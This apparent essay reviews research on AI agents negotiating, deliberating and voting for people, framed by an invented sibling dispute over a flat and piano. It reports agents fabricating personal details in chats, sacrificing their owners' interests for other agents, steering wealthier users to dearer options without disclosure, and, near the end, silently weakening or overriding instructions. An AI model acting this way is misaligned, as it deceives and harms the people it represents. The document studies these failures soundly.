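The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of the time, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which copy counted only after completing a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, and its agents had made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The owners then met and handed over the goods. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

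So agents can close real deals for people after a very short interview. But these people were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agents. They were also mostly selling things they wanted to get rid of, whereas Ana and Ben both want the piano.

Two of the mistakes would have mattered more in a family dispute. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. It had judged his taste correctly but lacked a simple fact about his life. A test of preferences would not have caught this, since he presumably likes that snowboard. Ana's agent would make the same kind of mistake if it gave up the piano to get a March sale a week after she refinanced her loan. Ana can prevent this by updating the profile before the talks start.

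The other mistake was that an agent made up details its owner hadn't given it. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them blamed its slow reply on a move to a new home and mentioned a conversation-starting chair there. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a person chatting online, which fits the account of role-play by Shanahan and colleagues. A fuller profile might not stop an agent from adding such details. If Ana's agent falsely told Ben that she had no room for a piano, he would either catch the lie and blame her, or believe it and plan accordingly.

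### What a stronger model buys

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the estimated price differences could be too large if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

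The price effects nearly cancel when both sides upgrade, because the seller gains $2.68 and the buyer takes back $2.45. On price, a better model mostly moves money from one party to the other. Ana and Ben can avoid much of this by agreeing to use the same model. If they don't, the sibling who pays for a more expensive subscription may get a better deal, and Vaccaro warns of the same problem across society. Strong agents could help people bargain who could never afford a representative, but they could also widen the gap if mainly rich people get them.

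The side that gets the worse deal may not notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 as the midpoint. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because deals unfair in opposite directions also average out to 4.

The participants' rankings are harder to dismiss, because each person saw and ranked their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one, a split that could easily be chance. A group of 28 is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. But Ana will see only one result, with nothing to compare it to, so her satisfaction is a poor measure of how well her agent bargained.

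Telling an agent to be tough made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for asking price, the remaining difference could be chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell. The agents weren't simply ignoring their instructions, since one haggled throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request. Still, the comparison is rough because participants chose their own style. Anthropic also notes some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies did affect their agents' results.

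Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, had employees in six offices trade books through their agents. Colliander reports that 201 people took part, and that the researchers told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everybody got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus gained six times as much. In Vaccaro's negotiations, warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. On this evidence, a ruthless agent would gain Ana little or nothing, and she could lose Ben's goodwill.

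### Advisor, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, the AI didn't need a profile to work out what its player wanted, because each of the 243 players received coloured chips and a private value for each colour. In groups of three, players took turns proposing swaps, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. After nine turns, everyone kept whatever value they had gained.

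Each group played three games, one with an advisor that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that acted for the player. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose not to use it on any turn. The researchers measured each group's gain as a share of the most it could have gained. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had reached 0.537.

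| Help available | Change in the group's gain | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |
| None | – | 21% |

People preferred the advisor, often because it left them in control, but groups did best with the delegate. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is weak, though. The researchers call it significant in the paper's abstract, but the p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 when they corrected for multiple comparisons.

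The paper attributes the gap to what people did with the advice. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. After hearing from the coach, players stuck to their decision to accept or decline 96% of the time. Time pressure may have contributed, because the AI took about ten seconds of a 60-second turn, leaving players less time to consider its suggestions.

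This explanation doesn't fit all of the data. Accepted offers that players made with the advisor's help created nearly as much value as those from delegates (3.20 per trade compared with 3.29), and there were about as many of them. The bigger difference was in offers made without any AI, which averaged 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games. The delegates may have improved everyone's offers. Or, by the paper's own caveat, the better bargainers in delegate games may have chosen to play by hand.

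Ana also has better reasons than these players to want an advisor. They were strangers identified by animal names, and only chips counted in the game. When Ana softens an offer to Ben, she may be correcting the agent's mistake about what she wants, or protecting something it hasn't accounted for. The paper suggests a compromise in which the delegate sends its offer after a set time unless the user vetoes it. That might suit small purchases. For the flat, Ana's silence shouldn't count as approval, because she could be at work when the time runs out.

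### One system, two clients

If both siblings use the same company's model, it could try to serve them jointly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), reports something similar in the book market, where some of the cooperative agents deliberately accepted a book lower on their person's list so that every agent could get one. This may have been better for the market as a whole, but the people those agents represented got books they wanted less. Ana should agree before her agent makes this kind of sacrifice for Ben.

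A fixed procedure would at least make the terms clear in advance. It may also suit current agents better than open conversation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble dealing with peers that have their own goals.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to divide resources fairly and resolve conflicting preferences. For the piano, each agent could submit a sealed bid. The sibling whose agent bid more would take the piano and pay the other sibling half of that bid. Say the piano is worth €5,000 to Ana and €3,000 to Ben, and their agents bid those amounts. Ana gets the piano and pays Ben €2,500, which leaves her €2,500 ahead and gives him more than half of what the piano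 is worth to him.

Suppose Ana's agent relies on her old email about the monster and bids €100. Ben gets the piano and pays her €1,500. By the agent's estimate, Ana has done very well, because she has received €1,500 for something she didn't want. No auction can correct a bid based on a mistake about what she wants. Bids also depend on how much money people can spare, and Ana has a loan to repay.

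Agents do make such procedures easier to run. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect them to make it easier to find out what people want, communicate it and draw up contracts. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and less transparent prices, and leave open whether people will be better off overall. Two agents could compare hundreds of packages for the flat in an afternoon, but Ana would still have to read the one they chose.

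### How hard an agent should press

In October 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic had consulted law firms about how an agent should press a client's case. The articles by Colliander and 凤凰网, both published on October 19, take the story from the *Financial Times*, so they don't corroborate each other. The newspaper attributed the story to two unnamed people who knew the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

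By their account, Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers fight for a client while respecting the need for a fair outcome. An unnamed source also said that the company was weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. Another idea was a document, signed by the user, confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares this to a power of attorney, but the comparison doesn't settle whether deals made under it would bind anyone.

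The story is plausible, given what the company has published. Project Deal, from April, says that the policy and legal frameworks for such agents don't exist yet. A signed document would also be a sensible place to record Ana's walk-away point and her limits on tactics. But the comparison with lawyers is imperfect, because a law firm would normally refuse to represent both Ana and Ben in the same quarrel, while one company's model may well work for both.

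### Wrong about the person, or weak at bargaining

When Ana dislikes a deal, her agent may have misunderstood what she wanted, or it may have understood and failed to get it. A stronger model would help with weak bargaining but not with a wrong profile of Ana. If the profile is wrong, a stronger model might even be more effective at trading away the piano she wanted to keep.

Project Swap could separate these causes because each participant had also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare the agent's ranking with the person's own. After a five-minute chat, the two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, which Anthropic calls surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though random guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well on the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they represented. Bargaining skill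 mattered too, since changing the model affected the results more than changing the instructions did.

The same split applies to a single deal. Suppose the flat will sell for €300,000 and Ben would accept any of the packages below. The piano is worth €5,000 to Ana, but her agent estimates its value to her at €0.

| Package | Value according to the profile | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| March sale, Ben gets the piano | €150,000 | €150,000 |
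| June sale, Ana gets the piano | €148,200 | €153,200 |
| June sale, Ben gets the piano | €148,200 | €148,200 |

The agent agrees to a June sale and lets Ben have the piano, which leaves Ana €5,000 short of her best package. The wrong profile accounts for €3,200 of this loss, because even a perfect negotiator using it would have aimed for the March sale, which is worth that much less to her than the best package. Weak bargaining accounts for the other €1,800, because the agent failed to get the March sale even though Ben would have accepted it.

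Ana rarely knows what Ben would have accepted. Researchers deal with this by rerunning the negotiation, and she can do the same with an invented dispute. If a different model gets a better deal from the same profile, the original agent bargained badly. If the same model does better after she corrects the profile, the problem was the profile. She should run each version several times to allow for chance.

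An easier check is for her to rank eight or ten possible packages when she tests the agent's predictions before the real talks, and have the agent predict her ranking. If its ranking matches hers but it still brings back a package from near the bottom, she can read its messages to see whether it proposed the better ones and how quickly it gave them up.

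## Sending agents to deliberate for a group

The roof above the siblings' flat leaks. The building's nine owners, counting Ana and Ben separately, have to agree on how much to pay into the repair fund for each flat every year. Ana hopes to sell soon and wants €400. Ben would rather keep the flat and rent it out, so he wants €500 and a proper repair. Nobody enjoys the owners' meetings, and one neighbour suggests leaving the discussion to everyone's AI agents.

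An agent's mistakes are harder to notice in a group than in a negotiation between two people. Ana will find out if her agent gives away the piano, but if it is one of nine agents that wrote a statement about the repair fund, she can't easily tell whether a disappointing result reflects her neighbours' views or her agent's error.

### A mediator that simulates a vote

The Habermas Machine uses AI only to draft statements, while people still do the arguing. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model turned the group's opinions into many candidate statements. A second model, called a personalized reward model,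 used each person's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each candidate. These predictions gave a ranking of the candidates for each person, and the software counted each ranking as if it were a ballot.

The participants ranked the most successful candidate statements themselves. They then criticized the winning statement in private, the machine drafted revised statements, and the participants ranked those too. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

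The machine counts ballots by the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one wins. If there is no such candidate, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method gives priority to the strongest majorities. Its advantage over counting first choices is that near-identical statements don't split the vote. Suppose the nine owners rank three proposals:

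| Owners | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €450 from January | €450 from February | No increase |
| 2 | €450 from February | €450 from January | No increase |
| 4 | No increase | €450 from January | €450 from February |

"No increase" wins with four votes if only first choices count, although five of the nine owners want to pay more. If the options are compared two at a time, "€450 from January" wins, because it beats "no increase" by 5 to 4 and the February version by 7 to 2.

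A predecessor of the machine, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), predicted how much each person would agree and combined the predictions. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that this treats the strength of different people's feelings as comparable and may reward exaggeration. With rankings, an owner who calls the increase an outrage can do no more than put it last.

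So even a mediator relies on a model of each person. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the Habermas Machine infers participants' preferences, while other systems ask for them. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated vote, which relies on this inference, was the main reason people liked the statements. The reward model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, did better than a larger, more modern model that was only prompted.

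But the machine's task is easier than a representative's. It works from what the person has just written about the question under discussion, and its predictions only decide which drafts people see, so a wrong prediction can at most keep back a draft that someone would have liked. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that the predictions may be worse for people who don't write in standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions, and asking for more information when a prediction is uncertain.

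In the experiments, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this is weak evidence about how the machine compares with professionals. In groups that disagreed, 29% of people held the minority view on average, and the first drafts gave that view a weight of 0.29. Its weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, seemingly because people in the minority noticed what was missing and objected.

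A statement can be popular without coming from a good discussion. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), several critics of the machine say participants must also be able to trace and contest how it represents their contributions. That becomes harder when an agent contributes for them.

### When agents write the opinions and cast the votes

Like the Habermas Machine, Habermolt aims for a single consensus statement and uses the same voting method, but its users don't have to take part in the discussion. Low and colleagues designed each agent to check the open discussions on a schedule and join those for which it rates its notes about the user as sufficient. The agent then writes an opinion of two to four sentences from those notes alone. The prompt forbids hedging and instructs the model to say that it has no clear position if the profile doesn't indicate one.

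Next, the agent ranks all the candidate statements. It can read everyone's opinions and may propose a new statement if an important position is missing. Discussions have no rounds, so when a new statement arrives, the software inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recounts the votes. A proposal that Ana would hate therefore stays in the middle of her ranking until her agent updates the ranking.

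A user can also send the agent to a particular discussion, and the agent first interviews the user about that topic. Low and colleagues could therefore check whether opinions written from memory were more alike than those written after an interview. They converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair in the same discussion. Two opinions with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score much lower.

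| Source of the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt agent, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| User's own agent, running elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| Habermolt agent, after a topic interview | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all of the agents had substantial notes about their users. Opinions from the agents running elsewhere were just as similar. Those agents presumably used a wider range of models, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one model.

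The most likely explanation is that the model's prior fills in whatever the notes leave out. Low and colleagues consider their evidence only suggestive, and I am slightly more cautious than they are. Just 33 opinions came from interviews, and people interviewed about a topic have usually chosen it, so they may have had more distinctive views to begin with. The direct test would be to have an agent write an opinion from memory, then interview the same user about the same topic and compare the two.

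Agents with longer profiles wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly less distinctive. The correlation between profile length and similarity to everyone else's opinions was 0.15. This may be because people with long profiles resemble one another.

### Statements that suit everyone and settle nothing

All nine owners could endorse "The owners should share the cost of repairs fairly", but that wouldn't get the leaking roof repaired. "The treasurer collects €450 from each flat by 1 June" would, but Ana might vote against it. Low and colleagues would call the first statement representative and the second actionable. They compared ten ways of producing a statement to see whether any achieved both qualities.

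They used the opinions from ten real discussions. For each agent, a language model read the profile and opinion and judged whether the new statement or a baseline statement represented that person better. It also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something like a drafted law. Two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, served as judges. Three of the ten methods show the pattern:

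| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge) | Preferred to the baseline (Claude judge) | Actionable, 1 to 5 (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads all the opinions (baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |
| The same, with an instruction to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Habermolt's agents and vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two qualities trade off, because a statement that stays close to what everyone shares tends to be generic. That makes sense, but the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the judge. The GPT judge rated the specific statement far less representative than Habermolt's. The Claude judge put the two only six points apart on representativeness and rated the specific one nearly twice as actionable.

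Neither judge checked with a user. Both relied partly on the opinion the agent had written, so if Ana's agent wrote something bland, a bland statement would appear to represent her well. Habermolt's winning statements also scored surprisingly low, at about 2, given that the ranking prompt instructs agents to rank vague statements low.

As one remedy, the researchers suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. But the owners disagree about the specifics of the repair fund, the €450 and the 1 June deadline, and if the rewrite adds these after the vote, nobody will have voted on them.

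### Corrections that hardly anyone makes

Habermolt lets users edit everything an agent does for them, including its notes, opinions, rankings and proposed statements. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, 8 had revised one.

That could mean that the other 83 were satisfied or that they never looked. To prompt users to review their agent's actions, the platform sends each of them a weekly email with the unreviewed action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. But the model compares the actions with the agent's stored notes, so it can't detect a mistake in the notes. If Ana's notes described the piano as a monster, the model would rate an opinion that she wanted to get rid of it as low-risk.

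When users objected, they could tell the agent what was wrong and have it try again. Low and colleagues looked at 12 such exchanges, about half of which followed an email flagging risky opinions for review. Users saved a revised opinion in nine of the exchanges and gave up in the other three.

Some users thought the agent had overstated their view, and one changed its description of AI from "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". Others wanted it to acknowledge a second position too. The prompt may have caused both complaints, because it told the agent not to hedge or present both sides. Another user couldn't understand the agent's expert prose at all and asked for something simpler.

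The rewrites also had problems. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent accepted the point but still concluded in favour of a world government, and the user did not pursue it further. In two of the nine saved revisions, the user had substantially edited the new text by hand.

Saving a correction usually updates the notes, which helps in later discussions, but it doesn't change opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere. If an agent has misrepresented Ana in a dozen discussions, she has to find and fix each one. The platform also doesn't record whether a user is correcting the agent or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it is when they make the edit, which seems worth the extra click.

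### What gives an agent influence

Habermolt's agents write opinions and vote, but they don't talk to each other. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago had an agent interview each person and then join a discussion with four other agents. Each agent sent one message per round, and a separate model drafted and revised the group's policy as the agents talked.

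The researchers began with invented people, played by language models, and had agents representing these people write rules for swarms of AI agents. The representatives agreed so quickly that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. The invented people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it in 69% of policies from groups they had no part in. A requirement for human approval of certain actions appeared in 916 of the 1,000 policies, so much of the apparent success came from rules that almost any group would have written.

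Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task where one person's gain is another's loss. The agents had to divide a budget among four priorities, such as different ways of protecting privacy from AI. The researchers measured how close the group's budget came to the one the person wanted:

Similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 25 and 15, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

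Across 5,947 simulated discussions, agents got results closer to what their person wanted when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, gave the person's preferred numbers, or spoke later in the round. Telling agents to argue more analytically made no detectable difference. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

The researchers then ran 6,000 more discussions using only Google's Gemini models. The final budgets were 75.0% similar to what each person wanted, compared with 68.8% for budgets from groups that didn't include the person's agent. Being represented was therefore worth 6.2 points. The same runs show how much of that could depend on style:

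| Change | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Aim for 100 words a message instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Be as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible | about 3.1 |
| State the person's numbers instead of leaving them out | 2.5 |
| Exaggerate those numbers instead of leaving them out | 2.1 |
| Speak last instead of first | 1.8 |
| Use the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

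(The first two figures extend the average effect of a small change across the whole range.)

The advantage of having a long-winded agent rather than a terse one is thus about half the advantage of having an agent at all. If Ben tells his agent to write at length and hold firm, while Ana tells hers to be brief and polite, the agreed repair fund will shift towards his figure for reasons unrelated to the roof. The owners could avoid most of this by setting a word limit and changing the speaking order each round.

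Ana's instructions should include the €400. She doesn't need to claim that she wants €350, because in the Gemini discussions exaggerating worked no better than being accurate, and in the original ones it worked less well.

### How people rated being represented

In the same study, 746 Americans each tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy on its own, using four mock interviews to represent everyone else.

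| Process | Satisfaction, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| Being represented by an agent | 6.9 |
| A single AI system | 6.1 |

People clearly preferred having a representative to leaving everything to one system, but most preferred to speak for themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation. That figure matches the longer questionnaire people filled in after each process. On the ratings in the table, representation closed only a little over half of the gap (0.8 of 1.5 points). On fairness, representation and direct participation were too close to tell apart.

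Participants also generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. But these answers explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and being represented. Some missed having control, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", so an agent can evidently describe someone's views well but fail to defend them.

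The study measured satisfaction and perceived accuracy, so its findings don't show that the agents got the results people would have reached themselves, which is Jarrett and colleagues' standard for a representative. Testing this would have required comparing the budget an agent obtained with the one the same person obtained on the same topic against the same opponents. People's positions before the discussion can't replace that comparison, because participating directly changed their own preferred budgets slightly more than being represented did.

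In every discussion, even when people spoke for themselves, the other four participants were AI agents. Ana therefore can't learn from the ratings what it would be like to argue with eight neighbours, some of whom remember the quarrel about the bicycle shed. People were evenly split when asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans, but nobody in the study had tried a human discussion.

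### Agreement that nobody reached

Suppose a language model that knows nothing about the owners would suggest paying €430 a year. Ana wants €400 and Ben wants €500. Each sibling's agent gives the person's view a weight of 70% and the model prior a weight of 30%:

Ana's agent: 0.7 × 400 + 0.3 × 430 = 409

Ben's agent: 0.7 × 500 + 0.3 × 430 = 479

The gap between the two agents' figures has shrunk from €100 to €70, though neither Ana nor Ben has changed position. This is called false consensus: agents agree with one another more than the people they represent do. If the prior has weight w, the remaining gap is always (1 − w) times the original, whatever figure the prior favours.

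That figure does affect who loses. Ana's agent has given up €9 and Ben's €21, so the midpoint falls from €450 to €444. Adding more owners doesn't correct this shift. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, but here every agent moves towards the same €430, so their average does too. Using the same model for everyone is a sensible precaution when Ana and Ben negotiate over a price, but it makes a shared prior more likely.

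If the same pull acts again in every round of discussion, the positions keep converging:

| Round | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the siblings want | €400 | €500 | €100 |
| 1 | €409 | €479 | €70 |
| 2 | €415 | €464 | €49 |
| 3 | €420 | €454 | €34 |

By the third round, this looks like a successful negotiation. The agents could even agree on an amount that neither sibling wants. With a prior of €300, they would be at €349 and €398 after two rounds, and might well settle on €375.

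The 30% figure is invented, but there is decent evidence for the first step, that agents start out closer together than their principals. Peng and colleagues' digital twins varied less than the people they represented, and Habermolt's opinions show a similar pattern in actual use.

There is less evidence that agents drift further during a discussion. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions moved towards the model's prior during a debate. They also cite work showing that groups of interacting agents can develop biases that none of them has alone. The debate study used older models and assigned positions, so it doesn't show how far a current model with a detailed profile would drift. The drift may well be smaller when the profile states a figure, such as €400, than when the agent has to infer one.

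Asking people for their views afterwards can show whether they really agree. Participants rated their own positions before and after using the Habermas Machine, and in one set of experiments the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. The agents' owners can make a similar check by each writing down a private figure before the agents begin. Someone then compares the spread of those figures with the spread of the agents' opening positions. If the agents start out much closer together than their owners, the discussion didn't cause that difference.

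### Votes on policies and shares

Some proposals skip the discussion and just have agents vote. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested a version of Hidalgo's idea in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on data from half the participants and had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political orientation.

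The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and most of the others about 69% or 70%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models also usually beat a rule that assumes left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that the rule cannot predict a choice, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time. They did better for left-wing and university-educated participants than for others. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones might do better.

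But the profiles didn't include each person's views on particular policies, so I would call this a good model of types of voter rather than a set of personal representatives.

A model's predictions work better for estimating what the whole group wants. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised that to about 75%. The building's owners could use such an estimate to decide which proposals to discuss first, without letting the model vote on anyone's behalf.

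Shareholder votes suit agents because few people want to cast them. Many people own shares through funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. When Vanguard offered investors a choice of voting policies in a pilot, only 2% of those eligible signed up. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an agent that estimates how likely that investor is to support a proposal. The fund would weight each estimate by the investor's share of the money and add the results. If one investor with 60% of the money has a 0.9 chance of voting yes and another with 40% has a 0.2 chance, the estimated support is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%.

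Fulay and colleagues report no accuracy figure for individual investors. They suggest collecting real votes on existing proposals to see how well the agents predict them. The available evidence concerns overall results. The Deal (2025) reports a study by Matthew Souther and Choonsik Lee, who gave an AI system a large advisory firm's published voting guidelines and the arguments from both sides. When the system recommended voting for a proposal, support was 2% to 6% higher than when it recommended voting against, even after they accounted for the firm's own recommendation. The system's recommendations therefore give some indication of how shareholders as a whole will vote, but an investor can't tell from overall support whether an agent would cast her own vote correctly.

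## Telling when an agent follows its picture of the person instead of the person

Most of the mistakes so far come from agents that know too little about their principal. An agent can also go wrong by acting on its profile of Ana after she has told it exactly what she wants. Suppose she says she is keeping the piano, but her agent gives it to Ben because of the old email about the monster. This is substitution, which means acting on a profile of a person when the person has said otherwise or the agent could have asked.

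### Three versions of one instruction

Ben's agent proposes that he take everything in the living room, including the piano, and that Ana take the kitchen things. Ana's agent has the old email in its profile and can reach her by phone. Whether it is following its picture of her instead of Ana herself depends on what she has told it.

Suppose Ana tells her agent, "Divide up the furniture with Ben, but I'm keeping the piano." If the agent accepts a proposal that gives Ben the piano, based on its profile of her, it has put that profile ahead of her instruction. This is true even if Ana turns out to be relieved, because she had already settled the question.

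If Ana tells the agent to "divide up the furniture with Ben," it has to make choices she hasn't specified. It can reasonably let Ben have a worn armchair without calling her if her emails show that her flat is full, because the chair matters too little to justify a call. If it gives up the piano on similar evidence, it is substituting its picture of Ana for Ana herself, because a wrong guess would hurt her far more than a call would inconvenience her.

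Ana tells her agent, "Divide up the furniture with Ben, but leave the piano out of it." She means that the piano isn't up for negotiation, but the agent thinks she doesn't want it. If it would have read those words the same way for anybody, this is an honest error. If it chose that reading because of the email, it used its profile of Ana to decide something she could have cleared up with one text message.

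So whether an action is substitution depends on what caused it, not on its outcome. If a(i, m) is what the agent does with instruction i and profile m, then a(i, m) should be the same for every m on any point that i specifies. On points that i leaves open, the action may vary with m, but only when the agent's guess is good enough that it doesn't need to ask the person, which is the earlier condition (1 − p) × L < c. Any other influence of the profile on the action is substitution.

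### Dearer flights for wealthier users

The largest test of this comes from shopping. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 experiments in which 13 AI agents recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes to invented users. There were 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each agent picked five options from a fixed list of 200, so no seller could change a price. Some agents could look up the user's details, while others had only the user's inbox. The researchers measured the gap between rich and poor users who made the same request:

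Δ = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users

Eight of the 13 models recommended dearer options to wealthier users in every domain that gave reliable results. These are some of the gaps when agents could look up everything:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
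| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |

Larger models were no better, and within the GPT-5 family the gap grew with size. The smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-2B, showed almost no gap on flights, but it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials. GPT-5-nano's result is more encouraging, because it found the financial information but made little use of it.

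Personal information changed the agents' recommendations more for wealthy users than for poor users. The flights that agents with this information recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended by agents that knew nothing about the user, while the flights they recommended to poor users cost $51 less. The insurance they recommended cost $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poor users.

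Much of this isn't clearly substitution by the definition above, because "I have a meeting in Chicago" leaves the price open and a rich traveller may well want the better seat. The clear cases are those where the user asked for the cheapest flight. In those cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208, but the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The finding that capability doesn't help therefore needs qualifying, since these two models steered people strongly when the request was open but mostly complied when asked for the cheapest flight. When agents recommended more expensive flights to people who had asked for cheap ones, they rarely mentioned the trade-off.

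A price limit worked better than the word "cheapest", bringing the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent reads "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can afford. Ana's agent could similarly read "a good price" as any price that pays off her loan. A specific figure leaves the agent less to interpret, but Ana still has to give it the right one, and her limit of €290,000 was a mistake.

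Whether hiding information helped depended on which information was hidden. Blocking the user's finances shrank flight gaps from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17. Blocking employment instead raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the agent relied more on the remaining financial details.

When agents had to work from the inbox and could read all of it, they showed about a third of the flight gap on average. Letting them open only two emails widened the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $248 after two emails and $59 with the full inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, and in 97% of its two-email trials it opened both financial emails. So to keep her loan from influencing her agent, Ana has to remove the lender's reminders and the bank statements as well as the line in her profile.

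These experiments used invented users who were clearly rich or clearly poor and made one request each. Real people give more mixed signals, so the gaps may be smaller in practice.

An agent can also override an instruction when it has no profile of the person. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 business tasks, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. It counted how often each model weakened or changed the instruction without disclosing it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, about three quarters of the replies acknowledged that the model had followed its own judgment.

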